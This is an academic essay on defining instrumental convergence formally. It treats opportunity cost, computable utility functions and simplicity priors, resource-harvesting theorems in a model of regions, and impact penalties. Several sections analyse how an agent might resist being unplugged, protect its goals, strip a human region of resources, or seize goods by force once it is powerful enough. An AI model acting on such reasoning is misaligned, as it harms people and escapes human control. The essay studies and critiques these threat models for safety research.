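# Instrumental convergence and opportunity cost: how to define them formally, and what a theorem over all computable utility functions would require

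## Goals, means and computable utility functions

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different goals to favour the same means, such as gathering resources, staying in existence and keeping options open. The idea comes from the study of advanced artificial intelligence, where it offers a way to predict some of a machine's behaviour without knowing its goals. Opportunity cost, an older notion from economics, is the value of the best alternative an agent gives up by choosing as it does. It matters here because a means can help with nearly every goal and still be worse, for nearly every goal, than some alternative. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, gives the example of buying a 20,000-dollar plane ticket to San Francisco when a 400-dollar ticket would also get the traveller there.

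### Final goals and the means they share

An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal because it leads to a final goal. Suppose one agent's only final goal is to make paperclips and another's is to make diamonds. The products have almost nothing in common, yet both agents need matter and free energy, and the best way to carry power to a paperclip factory is probably also the best way to carry it to a diamond factory. Neither agent has to value energy for its own sake, just as people in Arbital's example buy plane tickets because they want to be somewhere else, not because they like buying tickets.

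In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He lists drives to model and improve oneself, to turn one's goals into an explicit utility function and act rationally on it, to protect that function from modification, to protect oneself, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. His usual example is a chess robot, which can't win games while unplugged. If it cares only about winning, it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) adds that the robot would also benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books.

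In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its present name and worded it more carefully. His instrumental convergence thesis is that attaining any of several things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He names self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, resources and better technology.

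That thesis moves from the claim that something "would raise the chance of success" to the claim that agents are "likely to pursue" it, without accounting for opportunity cost. The first claim compares having the thing with not having it, whereas the second depends on everything else the agent could do instead. Bostrom accounts for this only in his qualifications. In a footnote, he imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips and argues that it could go on acquiring resources forever to check and recheck its count, but only so long as no other action had a higher expected utility. He also allows that expansion may not be worth the investment for agents whose technology requires many resources.

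### Outcomes, lotteries and policies on one small tree

Comparing alternatives exactly requires a little decision theory. The setting here is a tree, as in the philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Some forks in the tree are choices, others are chance events with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in an outcome. An outcome is whatever the agent's utility function ranks. The function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers.

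Suppose an agent runs a workshop, and the day can end with paperclips, diamonds or a wrecked workshop. The agent can build at once with an old machine, which makes only paperclips and wrecks the workshop with probability 0.5. Or it can first connect a power line, which succeeds with probability 0.8 and wrecks the workshop with probability 0.2. If the connection succeeds, the agent can then make either paperclips or diamonds.

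A policy is a complete rule saying what the agent does in every situation it may meet. (Tarsney's word is "strategy".) Each policy fixes a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over outcomes:

| Policy | Paperclips | Diamonds | Wreck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build at once | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Connect power, then make paperclips | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Connect power, then make diamonds | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

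The option set is the set of lotteries an agent can still bring about from a given situation. At the start it contains these three. Once the power is on, it contains two, paperclips for certain and diamonds for certain; after the decision to build at once, only one lottery remains. (If a policy may toss coins, the option set also contains mixtures of these lotteries, but a mixture's expected utility is an average of its parts and so never beats the best of them.)

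The expected utility of a lottery is the sum, over outcomes, of probability times utility:

$$E[u] = \sum_o p(o)\,u(o)$$

An expected utility maximiser follows a policy whose lottery makes this sum as large as possible. Suppose the paperclip agent assigns utility 1 to paperclips and 0 to everything else. Its three policies have expected utilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0, so it connects the power. The diamond agent, which assigns 1 to diamonds and 0 to everything else, gets 0, 0 and 0.8, so it also connects the power, and the two agents converge. But an agent that assigns 1 to the wreck and 0 to everything else gets 0.5 from building at once and 0.2 from either of the other policies, so it does not connect the power. Its opportunity cost of connecting the power is 0.5, which is more than the 0.2 it would get by connecting. The paperclip agent has the same opportunity cost, but it gets 0.8 by connecting.

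Let P, D and W be the utilities of paperclips, diamonds and wreck in this tree. Connecting the power is strictly best exactly when P > W or 0.8D > 0.5P + 0.3W. There are six ways to rank three outcomes without ties, and in four of them one of these conditions holds whatever the exact numbers. If the ranking from best to worst is wreck, paperclips, diamonds, building at once is always better. If it is wreck, diamonds, paperclips, either action can be better, depending on the sizes of the utility differences. So even for this tree, the claim that "most agents connect the power" is imprecise, because counting rankings doesn't settle how to divide the agents with this last ranking.

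Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the usual reason for assuming that agents maximise expected utility, which is that an agent that does otherwise can lose resources and gain nothing by its own standards. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in a circle. This reason is weaker than it sounds. Bostrom observes that an agent with incoherent beliefs has little to lose by them if it expects to meet no clever bookmaker, and Tarsney is sceptical of arguments from sure loss in general. Tarsney still assumes expected utility maximisation, because it restricts how an agent pursues its goals but is compatible with any ranking of outcomes. A theorem that rests on this assumption covers only expected utility maximisers.

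### What makes a utility function computable

A function on whole numbers is computable when some program, given any input, returns the right value and halts. Utilities are real numbers, many of them with endless decimals, so we have to define what it means for a program to return one. In 1936 Alan Turing called a number computable if a machine can write down its decimal expansion. *Computability and analysis* (Avigad and Brattka, 2012) describes the problem he found with this definition and his 1937 correction. Suppose a program produces increasingly accurate approximations to a number, and so far they are all 1/2. It can't safely write down the first binary digit, because the next approximation may fall just below 1/2. It is better to require that, for every $i$, the program return a fraction within $2^{-i}$ of the number. Both definitions pick out the same numbers, but only the second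 suits programs that take such numbers as input.

A utility function is computable if some computer program can calculate its value for every outcome, to any required precision. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) defines computable functions in general this way: the program receives an input and a number $y$, and returns the function's value to within $1/y$. For a utility function, the input is a description of an outcome. The definition puts no limit on running time. Arbital refers to a narrower class, utility functions that a program can evaluate in a realistic amount of time.

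The utility function "the number of paperclips, up to a million" is computable if the description of an outcome lists its contents. We get a utility function that is not computable by numbering the outcomes 0, 1, 2, … and giving outcome $n$ utility 1 if the $n$th computer program eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every $n$, whether the $n$th program halts, so no program can calculate this utility function. If there are finitely many outcomes, such as the three in the workshop, the utility function is a finite list of numbers, and it is computable exactly when each number on the list is.

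When utilities are computable, a program can discover that one outcome is better than another, but it can't in general confirm a tie. If two computable numbers differ, calculating both precisely enough will eventually show it. If they are equal, the approximations keep agreeing, and no general procedure can tell that they always will. Avigad and Brattka recount that the mathematician Émile Borel had already seen this problem around 1912.

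### Why there are only countably many, and no uniform distribution

A program is a finite string of 0s and 1s. We can list all such strings from shortest to longest, as Grünwald and Vitányi do: the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01, and so on. Every computable utility function has at least one program in this list, so there are only countably many computable utility functions, meaning at most as many as there are whole numbers.

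No program can list exactly the computable utility functions. Suppose one could, where there are infinitely many numbered outcomes and utilities lie between 0 and 1. We can then define a new function by calculating, for each outcome $n$, the $n$th listed function's value there to within 1/4. If the result is at least 1/2, the new function gives the outcome utility 0, and otherwise it gives it 1. The new function is computable, but it differs from the $n$th function at outcome $n$, so it is not on the list. A proof may still quantify over all computable utility functions, but any list a program produces will either miss some or include programs that don't compute a utility function.

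Countability also limits what many theorems can show about computable utility functions. With $n$ outcomes and utilities between 0 and 1, a utility function is a point in an $n$-dimensional cube, and Tarsney draws utility functions at random from that cube. *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* (2021) notes that there are only countably many computable real numbers, because there are only countably many machines. The computable points in the cube are therefore countable too, so they have zero total volume, and a random draw has probability zero of being computable. A theorem about "almost every" point in the cube could in principle be false of every computable one. However, every point in the cube has computable points arbitrarily close to it, since all points with rational coordinates are computable. If a counterexample survives small changes in the utilities,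 there is therefore a computable counterexample near it.

One cannot draw directly from the computable functions with equal probability, because a countably infinite set has no uniform distribution. The probabilities must add up to 1, but their sum is infinite if every function gets the same positive probability and zero if every function gets zero.

"Most computable utility functions" has no meaning until somebody chooses a weighting. Counting how many of the first $N$ functions in a list favour gathering resources, and letting $N$ grow, doesn't solve this, because the result depends on the order of the list. Suppose every second function favours gathering, so that the share tends to one half. If we rearrange the same functions so that two that don't favour gathering come before each one that does, the share tends to one third.

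### Program length and prefix-free codes

A natural way to choose unequal weights is by program length. A program of length $\ell$ gets weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. This fails if every binary string counts as a program, because the total weight is then infinite. There are $2^\ell$ strings of length $\ell$, so each of the infinitely many lengths contributes a total of 1.

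The remedy is to admit only some strings as programs, in such a way that no program is the beginning of another. A set of strings with this property is called prefix-free. Here is one with four codewords:

| Codeword | Length | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 110 | 3 | 1/8 |
| 111 | 3 | 1/8 |

The weights add up to 1. Without 111 they would add up to 7/8. To see why the total can never exceed 1, toss a fair coin repeatedly and write down 0 for heads and 1 for tails. The chance that the sequence begins with 110 is 1/8, which is that codeword's weight, and likewise for the others. Since no codeword begins another, the sequence can't begin with two different codewords, so these events exclude one another and their probabilities sum to at most 1. In general, if the codewords have lengths $\ell_1, \ell_2, \ldots$, then

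$$\sum_i 2^{-\ell_i} \le 1$$

This is Kraft's inequality, from his MIT master's thesis, *A device for quantizing, grouping, and coding amplitude-modulated pulses*. It also holds for infinite sets of codewords, which is the case that matters here. The codewords 0, 01, 1 and 11 break the rule, and their weights sum to 3/2. They are also ambiguous, since 011 could be 0 followed by 11, or 01 followed by 1.

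The restriction is minor, because one can make any set of programs prefix-free by writing each bit twice and ending with 01. For example, 101 becomes 11001101, and a machine that reads two bits at a time can stop when the two differ. Other methods add fewer bits. A machine whose programs form a prefix-free set is called self-delimiting, and *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* uses such machines to measure program length. Many programs on such a machine compute no utility function, so the weights of those that do add up to less than 1, and one divides by their total to get a probability distribution. This simplicity prior depends on the reference machine, the programming language in which one measures length.

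### The task

The claim that "almost any agent would want resources" can't be proved or refuted until its terms are defined. Tarsney judged in 2025 that the related claim about power still had no satisfactory general formalisation. "Any agent" needs a class of utility functions, and the computable ones are an attractive choice because they include every goal that a program could calculate. "Almost" needs a weighting, which can't be uniform for this class. "Want" has to mean that the agent's best policy includes gathering resources after counting the opportunity cost, since otherwise the 20,000-dollar ticket would qualify. Which policies count as gathering resources must not depend on the utility function, or the claim becomes true by definition.

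Adding a set of situations to this gives the universality claim that, in these situations, the best policies for all utility functions in the class, or for all but a set of small total weight, are of the stated kind. The workshop example is a counterexample to the version with "all". A very short program can compute the utility function that gives 1 to a wreck and 0 to everything else, and the best policy for that function is to leave the power line alone. We can't say whether such exceptions are rare until we fix the weighting, and a simplicity prior gives more weight to functions with short programs, like this one.

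## Measuring what an option or a resource costs the agent

The workshop agent that values only a wreck leaves the power line alone because building immediately is worth more to it. A universality claim requires a comparison like this for every utility function in the class, and therefore an exact measure of an option's opportunity cost to the agent.

### Opportunity cost and shortfall

Write $V_u(a)$ for the value of option $a$ to an agent with utility function $u$, meaning the highest expected utility the agent can still reach once it has chosen $a$. (Tarsney values a position in a decision tree in the same way, by the best lottery still available there.) In this notation, the opportunity cost of $a$ is

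$$C_u(a) = \max_{b \neq a} V_u(b)$$

The shortfall of $a$ is the amount by which this exceeds the value of $a$ itself, or zero if it doesn't:

$$S_u(a) = \max\{0,\; C_u(a) - V_u(a)\}$$

An expected utility maximiser takes only options with zero shortfall. If several options tie for best, they all have zero shortfall, and the theory doesn't determine which one the agent takes. In the workshop, connecting the power has a shortfall of 0.3 for the wreck agent and zero for the paperclip agent, although its opportunity cost is the same for both.

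Adding 10 to every utility doesn't change an agent's preferences, but it raises every opportunity cost by 10. It leaves every shortfall unchanged, so shortfall is the safer quantity to report. Multiplying every utility by 10 also preserves the agent's preferences, but it multiplies every shortfall by 10. We can therefore compare one agent's shortfalls with each other, but to average shortfalls over many agents we first have to choose a common scale for their utilities.

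Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, uses the same quantity with its sign reversed. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following some policy afterwards, and $V(s)$ is the expected total from following that policy from $s$ onward. The advantage function is the difference, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. For an optimal policy, $V(s)$ equals the largest $Q(s,b)$ over all actions $b$, so the advantage is never positive and the shortfall of $a$ is $-A(s,a)$. This holds only for optimal policies. Under a poor policy, an action can have a positive advantage, which learning algorithms use to identify actions to take more often.

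### Why a helpful means can go unchosen

Suppose a traveller with 25,000 dollars is choosing between Arbital's two plane tickets to San Francisco. The expensive ticket leaves the traveller with 5,000 dollars, and the cheap one leaves 24,600. If the trip matters enough, even the expensive ticket is better than staying at home. Its shortfall is the value to this traveller of the extra 19,600 dollars that the cheap ticket would leave, which is positive for almost any set of goals. So a ticket can be better than staying at home for nearly every traveller and still have a positive shortfall for nearly all of them, in which case hardly any would buy it.

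The same test applies to a class $X$ of policies, such as all those that include gathering resources. The value of the class is the value of its best member, and its opportunity cost is the value of the best policy outside it. Showing that $X$ beats doing nothing is therefore not enough. Arbital adds that convergence is more plausible for a broad class like "acquire resources" than for a narrow one like "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes". This follows from the definition, because adding policies to $X$ cannot lower the value of its best member or raise the value of the best policy outside it. But the claim becomes less informative as $X$ grows, and the class of all policies has zero shortfall for every agent.

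A known policy can still give us a lower bound. If spreading out and absorbing all reachable matter would give an unopposed paperclip maximiser $10^{55}$ paperclips, then an efficient one will get at least that many, and we should expect it to follow a policy outside this class only if that policy would produce more. Arbital applies the same test to "trade with humans and respect their property". Trading may produce more paperclips than doing nothing. But if we can see a way to get $10^{55}$ paperclips by breaking the rules and no way to get that many within them, we should doubt that respect for property is convergent, at least until somebody describes a better policy within the rules. This doesn't show that the rule-breaking policy is convergent either, since there may be a better one that nobody has thought of.

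In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) names two claims in Bostrom's thesis. "Goal Realization" is the claim that some things would help with a wide range of goals, and "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. If one utility function includes everything he cares about, his example is a case of opportunity cost. The robbery has a positive shortfall because he would lose more utility in other ways than he would gain from the money. He adds that Goal Pursuit doesn't specify how much of these things agents would pursue, and that the argument for catastrophic risk requires agents that pursue enough power to disempower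 humanity.

"X helps" can also be read as a claim about reasons rather than choices. On this reading, an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what "promotes" means. The natural answer is that an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely than some baseline, but each of the usual baselines has a counterexample.

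Suppose the baseline is doing nothing, and Artie will get a job only if he does nothing. Doing nothing is then the only way he can promote his goal, but it can't raise the probability above the baseline because it is the baseline. Suppose instead that the baseline is not doing the act in question. Artie will get the job if he writes to the head of the department or to the dean, and if he didn't write to one he would write to the other. Writing to the head of the department then makes no difference to the probability, although it guarantees him the job. Finally, suppose the baseline is the probability just before the act. Artie wants tenure, and he will publish regularly with probability 0.88, sporadically with probability 0.1 and never with probability 0.02. His chances of tenure would be 0.95, 0.75 and 0.001 respectively, so his chance beforehand is about 0.911. Publishing sporadically lowers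 it to 0.75 and would therefore count as working against tenure, which is absurd given how much worse it would be never to publish.

Sharadin's remedy is to compare acts in pairs. Publishing sporadically promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. The claim that gathering extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal is therefore incomplete until we specify an alternative. He concludes that the existing accounts of promotion undermine the argument for dangerous convergence. The remedy alone doesn't support that conclusion, because we can complete the claim. To predict a choice, we compare the act with every available alternative, and its shortfall is zero if it is at least as good as each of them. Whether gathering resources passes that test for most goals depends on what the alternatives are, and we can't settle that with a theory of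 promotion.

### What a wider choice is worth

Suppose option A leads to outcome 1, and option B leaves the agent a choice between outcomes 2 and 3. The agent knows its utilities but we don't, so we draw the three utilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent takes A only if outcome 1 is its favourite, so it takes B with probability 2/3.

The largest of $n$ such draws is on average $n/(n+1)$. The best of the three outcomes is therefore worth 3/4 on average, the better of outcomes 2 and 3 is worth 2/3, and outcome 1 is worth 1/2. This gives the expected shortfalls:

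| Option | Average value | Expected shortfall | Chance of being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 | 1/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 3/4 − 2/3 = 1/12 | 2/3 |

The average loss of 1/12 includes the two thirds of agents that lose nothing by taking B. The third that prefer A would lose an average of 1/4 if they had to take B.

Now charge a fee of $c$, in units of utility, for taking B. Let $m$ be the larger of the utilities of outcomes 2 and 3, which has density $2m$. The agent pays the fee if outcome 1 is worth less than $m - c$, and this has probability $m - c$ whenever $m$ is above $c$. The chance of B is therefore

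$$\int_c^1 (m-c)\,2m\,dm = \frac{2}{3} - c + \frac{c^3}{3}$$

When B offers two outcomes, the chance that the agent prefers it is 0.57 for a fee of 0.1, about even at 0.17, and 0.47 at 0.2. So a fee of one fifth of the utility scale reverses the majority. With $k$ outcomes and a fee of $c$, the chance is $k/(k+1) - c + c^{k+1}/(k+1)$. This rises as B offers more outcomes, but never exceeds $1 - c$. For nine outcomes, it falls from 0.9 without a fee to 0.7 with a fee of 0.2.

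If B also keeps outcome 1 available, it offers everything that A does and more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) states the general result that an agent's best attainable expected utility can't fall if it gets additional options at no cost and its old ones keep their values. Without a fee, B therefore has zero shortfall for every agent. But the third of agents whose favourite is outcome 1 gain nothing by choosing B over A, so even the smallest fee makes them take A. For any positive fee, the chance that an agent chooses B is the same as when B lacked outcome 1, because an agent that pays the fee and then picks outcome 1 would have done better with A. Sienicki and Sienicki add that acquiring resources in practice takes time, changes the environment and may provoke responses, so it is seldom a costless expansion of options.

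Often the fee is a risk and not a payment. Tarsney considers an agent that can accept a position now, or run a risk $p$ of some bad outcome for the chance of a position with more options. If the positions are worth $V_1$ and $V_2$ and the bad outcome is worth $z$, the agent takes the risk when $(1-p)V_2 + pz > V_1$, which is to say when

$$p < \frac{V_2 - V_1}{V_2 - z}$$

With values of 0.6, 0.8 and 0, the agent accepts any risk below one quarter. An agent that values the two positions equally accepts no risk.

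Economists use "option value" for a related benefit that depends on learning. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) showed that when developing a natural area is irreversible and the benefits are uncertain, the prospect of learning more is a reason to wait, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Suppose clearing a forest is worth 6, plus 1 if the owner does it this year, and keeping it will turn out to be worth either 0 or 10, with equal probability. If the owner will learn nothing more, keeping the forest is worth 5 on average, clearing it next year is worth 6, and clearing it now is worth 7. If the owner will learn next year what the forest is worth, waiting is worth 8 on average, because the owner can then clear it for 6 in the bad case and keep it for 10 in the good case. Learning therefore raises the value of waiting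 from 6 to 8, and this difference of 2 is the option value, which makes waiting the better choice. Someone who compares only fixed plans leaves it out of the opportunity cost of clearing, but $V_u$ includes it because a policy may depend on what the agent learns.

This differs from the advantage of B over A in the example with three outcomes. B's average value is 1/6 higher than A's, but that is an average over agents that an outside observer can't tell apart. Each of those agents knows its own utilities, and a third of them prefer A, so the observer's uncertainty doesn't give an agent a reason to keep its options open. For an agent that doesn't yet know its utilities and will learn them just before choosing between outcomes 2 and 3, the 1/6 is a gain in its own expected utility, and it will give up any smaller amount of utility to take B. If taking B lowers utility by 0.1, every such agent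 still takes it, compared with 57% of the agents that already know their utilities.

### What one more unit of a resource is worth

Resources usually come in amounts. Suppose an agent has 100 units of energy to divide between two projects, and its utility is $3\sqrt{x} + 4\sqrt{y}$ if it puts $x$ units into the first and $y$ into the second. The best division is $x = 36$ and $y = 64$, where the last unit adds the same utility in either project. The total utility is then $18 + 32 = 50$. With $R$ units to divide, the best utility is $5\sqrt{R}$.

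The shadow price of a resource is the rate at which the agent's best achievable utility rises as it gets more of the resource. Here the best achievable utility is $5\sqrt{R}$, so the shadow price is its slope, $5/(2\sqrt{R})$, or 0.25 per unit when $R$ is 100.

Suppose the agent could use 4 units in some region and get back 10, a net yield of 6. Its best utility would rise from 50 to $5\sqrt{106}$, or about 51.48. If we measure utility relative to the 50 it can get without the region, the opportunity cost of leaving the region alone and the shortfall are both about 1.48. This is slightly less than six times the shadow price, because the shadow price falls as the agent's resources increase. If the agent started with 10,000 units, the same region would add only about 0.15.

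If 40 units would meet a goal completely, the region is worth nothing to an agent that already has 100. The shadow price is zero, so the agent loses nothing whether it harvests the region or leaves it alone. More resources can therefore fail to attract an agent either because their shadow price is zero or because it is positive but less than what the agent would give up to get them. Assuming that more energy always serves the goal better rules out only the first case.

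### A model of regions and resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built these comparisons into a model of an agent that acts across a whole universe. They wanted to test the idea that a powerful agent might ignore the part of the universe where people live.

The universe consists of $n$ regions, each in one of finitely many states. At each time step, the agent chooses an action for every region. A region's next state is a deterministic function of its current state and the agent's action there.

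The agent also has a pool of resources. At each step it divides some of the pool among the regions and may keep the rest. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there, and each action returns a set of resources, which may include new ones. The agent can always halt in a region, which requires no resources. The next pool consists of the resources the regions return and those the agent kept. A resource can be energy, matter, a machine that turns some resources into others, or the means of reaching a distant region.

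A strategy is a sequence of actions and allocations that ends in halting everywhere. It is feasible if the agent has, at every step, the resources its actions call for. The utility of a strategy is the utility of the final state of the universe, and it is additive:

$$U(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(s_i)$$

The agent follows a feasible strategy that maximizes this. It is indifferent to region $i$ if $U_i$ has the same value for every state of that region. Such an agent acts in region $i$ only to increase the utility it gets from other regions.

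An action is null if it returns nothing beyond what the agent put in. A "cheap lunch" is a sequence of actions in one region in which every action returns everything the agent put in and at least one returns something new. A cheap lunch that needs no starting resources is a free lunch. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a cheap lunch, since they take energy to build and return it later. But the definition is stricter than this example suggests, because every action has to return what it used. Panels that return the energy only after ten steps don't qualify, unless one models building them and recovering the energy as a single step.

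### When the agent harvests a region it doesn't care about

Their first theorem is weak. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and some optimal strategy leaves the resources for a cheap lunch there free, then some optimal strategy takes a non-null action in that region. Harvesting the region then has zero shortfall, but leaving it alone may too, as it does for the goal that 40 units would meet.

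The second theorem is the important one. Let $U_0$ be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from region $i$. Suppose that:

1. the agent is indifferent to region $i$;
2. there is a cheap lunch in region $i$;
3. there is a strategy for the other regions that may need extra resources, and the cheap lunch uses only resources that this strategy doesn't need at the time;
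4. the cheap lunch supplies all those extra resources by the time the strategy needs them;
5. the strategy's utility $U_1$ is greater than $U_0$.

Then every optimal strategy includes at least one non-null action in region $i$.

By conditions 3 and 4, the agent can carry out the cheap lunch and the strategy together, which gives it $U_1$ plus the constant value of region $i$. A strategy with only null actions in region $i$ gets nothing new there, so its actions elsewhere must be possible without that region, and it gives at most $U_0$ plus the same constant. By condition 5 this is less, so the strategy is not optimal. The argument also shows that leaving region $i$ unharvested has a shortfall of at least $U_1 - U_0$.

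The agent with 100 units of energy fits these conditions if its two projects are regions and it starts work on them only after the harvest. It can then put 4 idle units into a region it doesn't care about and get back those 4 plus 6 more. $U_0$ is 50 and $U_1$ is about 51.48, so every optimal strategy includes a harvest. If 40 units were enough to meet its goal, no strategy could improve on $U_0$ and condition 5 would fail. Condition 3 also involves opportunity cost, because the harvest might not be worth it if the agent had a pressing use for the 4 units at that moment.

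The third theorem allows the agent to care about region $i$. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the best and worst values of $U_i$. The conclusion still holds if $U_1 > U_0 + \Delta_i$, because the gain elsewhere then outweighs the greatest possible harm in the region. In the example, the agent will harvest a region if $\Delta_i$ is at most 1. If $\Delta_i$ is 2 or more, the theorem doesn't apply, and the agent's choice depends on how much damage the harvest would do.

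Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent without preferences over a region will strip it of resources whenever doing so yields a net gain. This goes beyond their theorem, which requires the resources to be useful and guarantees only one resource-producing action. They prove that the agent strips a region almost completely in one toy model, the Bit Universe. Each region has $m$ bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or ruined. The agent can ruin a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. Suppose it gives region $h$, where people live, a weight of zero and every other region a positive weight. If at least $m$ bits outside $h$ start as 0, every optimal strategy ruins all the bits in $h$ or all but one, since there is nearly always a 0 elsewhere that the energy could turn into a 1. If $h$ has a positive weight,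 the agent still interferes with it, leaving at most one 0 there at the end.

Harvesting is unusually attractive in the Bit Universe. Energy has a positive shadow price as long as any bit that counts toward utility is still 0. Ruining a bit takes no equipment, and nobody resists. Delay doesn't reduce utility, because utility depends only on the final state and the agent can always add more steps.

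### Trade or seizure

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent indifferent to the people in a region will trade with them only as long as trade brings in more than any other way of getting the resources. They are replying to earlier arguments that powerful machines would leave people alone or deal with them fairly, and they cite Hall and Waser, who expected machines to cooperate for the gains from trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it is reasonable to expect trade from a machine that isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole, but not from one that could rearrange the region and that no one could stop.

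Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources. Trading with a region would bring it a net 8 units, while taking the region's goods by force would bring in 20 but use up 15. Trade raises its utility by 1.96 and force by only 1.23, so it trades. If the agent becomes strong enough that force uses up only 2 units, while its goal and the goods in the region stay the same, force raises its utility by 4.31, which is 2.35 more than trade does.

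The theorem doesn't distinguish between these cases. Buying goods in region $i$ gives an agent resources it didn't have, so buying is a non-null action. An agent that only traded there would therefore satisfy the theorem's conclusion. The prediction that an agent will seize resources comes from an additional premise about what force costs and yields.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also discuss Tipler, who held that resources are so abundant elsewhere that machines would have no need of ours. They answer that abundance elsewhere isn't enough, and that one would have to show that stripping the Earth costs more than it yields. This seems implausible to them, because each square metre of land receives about $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day and carries on average about $10^8$ joules of chemical energy in living matter. They are right about what one would have to show, but these figures cover only the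 yield, not the cost. An agent that already has a lot of energy may gain very little from more, as the fall from 1.48 to 0.15 illustrates, and then a small cost, or a slight concern for the people on Earth, is enough to keep it away.

### Objections to the model's assumptions

An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), accepts the mathematics but questions what it shows about artificial agents. Thorstad argues that an agent indifferent to people would unsurprisingly treat them badly, just as he grinds up coffee beans every morning because he cares little for their welfare. An argument for convergence has to cover a wide variety of agents, including those that do care about people. The third theorem covers some of these, but in Thorstad's view it shows only that an agent will sometimes move resources from one region to another, as most decision-makers do and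 often should. The theorem doesn't establish that such transfers would go so far as to disempower humanity, which would be surprising.

This objection is right about the theorems. They state when an agent harvests a region but not how many utility functions meet the conditions, so they don't yet establish anything about most agents. That would require showing that condition 5, or its counterpart with $\Delta_i$, holds for most utility functions in the class.

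Thorstad also observes that the weight of each region in the Bit Universe is assumed rather than derived. Designers could give the human region a large weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. But the agent would fill the region with 1s, which would benefit people only if they wanted 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves list two ways to avoid the problem. Designers could give the agent a utility function with the right incentives for human regions, or they could choose not to build agents that maximise a utility function at all.

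Thorstad also suggests that bounded utilities or risk aversion could make harmful transfers less attractive. Neither is enough in this model, because every utility function on finitely many states is already bounded and a universe without chance has no risk to avoid. A bound helps only if it makes the gain from extra resources smaller than the agent's concern for the region.

Tarsney objects to the structure of the model. The discrete regions and the particular rules for allocating and producing resources are substantial assumptions about the agent's situation, and a result that depends on them gives limited support to a thesis about a wide range of situations. The assumption of additive utility matters less than one might expect, because the proof of the second theorem needs only a utility function that ignores region $i$, and a version of the third holds without additivity if we replace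 $\Delta_i$ with twice the largest difference that the state of region $i$ can ever make to utility.

The separation of regions matters more, because what happens in one region can affect another only through the agent's resources. If the agent plunders region $i$, the inhabitants of region $j$ cannot close their ports or attack in return. Fear of retaliation is a common reason for not taking what belongs to others, and the model excludes it unless we merge the two regions. But if the agent cares about region $j$, it isn't indifferent to the merged region, so the second theorem doesn't apply. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real physics has no such boundaries, and that their model places the agent outside the world it acts on and assumes it finds the best strategy, however hard the search.

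### Measuring the effect on other goals

So far the question has been what a resource is worth to the agent that might take it. One can also ask how an agent's action changes what it could achieve if it had other goals. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner (2022) developed in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, uses this change as a penalty. The agent gets its reward for the task that its designers specified, minus a penalty for changing its ability to complete a range of auxiliary tasks. With auxiliary utility functions $u_1, \ldots, u_k$, a simple form of the penalty for an action $a$ is

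$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \left| V_{u_j}(a) - V_{u_j}(\text{do nothing}) \right|$$

Doing nothing is a poor baseline for predicting a choice, but it suits this purpose, because the penalty measures a change and not a preference. Turner's example is a factory robot with a badly specified reward. If it breaks expensive equipment, its designers can correct the reward afterwards but not the damage. Breaking the equipment would make many tasks harder, so an agent under this penalty has a reason to avoid it even if nobody thought to mention equipment. Turner found that randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to make agents cautious and still effective in small grid worlds, and that the method also worked in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life. (His measure of power averages attainable value over many goals instead of recording how it changes.)

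The penalty counts gains as well as losses, so it also discourages gathering resources. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is $3\sqrt{x} + 4\sqrt{y}$ and the agent has 100 units. Harvesting the region, which yields a net 6 units, then carries a penalty of 1.48. An agent that needs only 40 units to meet its own goal would do equally well with or without harvesting if there were no penalty, so any positive weight on the penalty makes it leave the region alone. An agent whose own goal is the same as the auxiliary one gains 1.48 by harvesting, so it leaves the region alone only if the penalty's weight is greater than 1.

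## Writing the convergence claim down precisely

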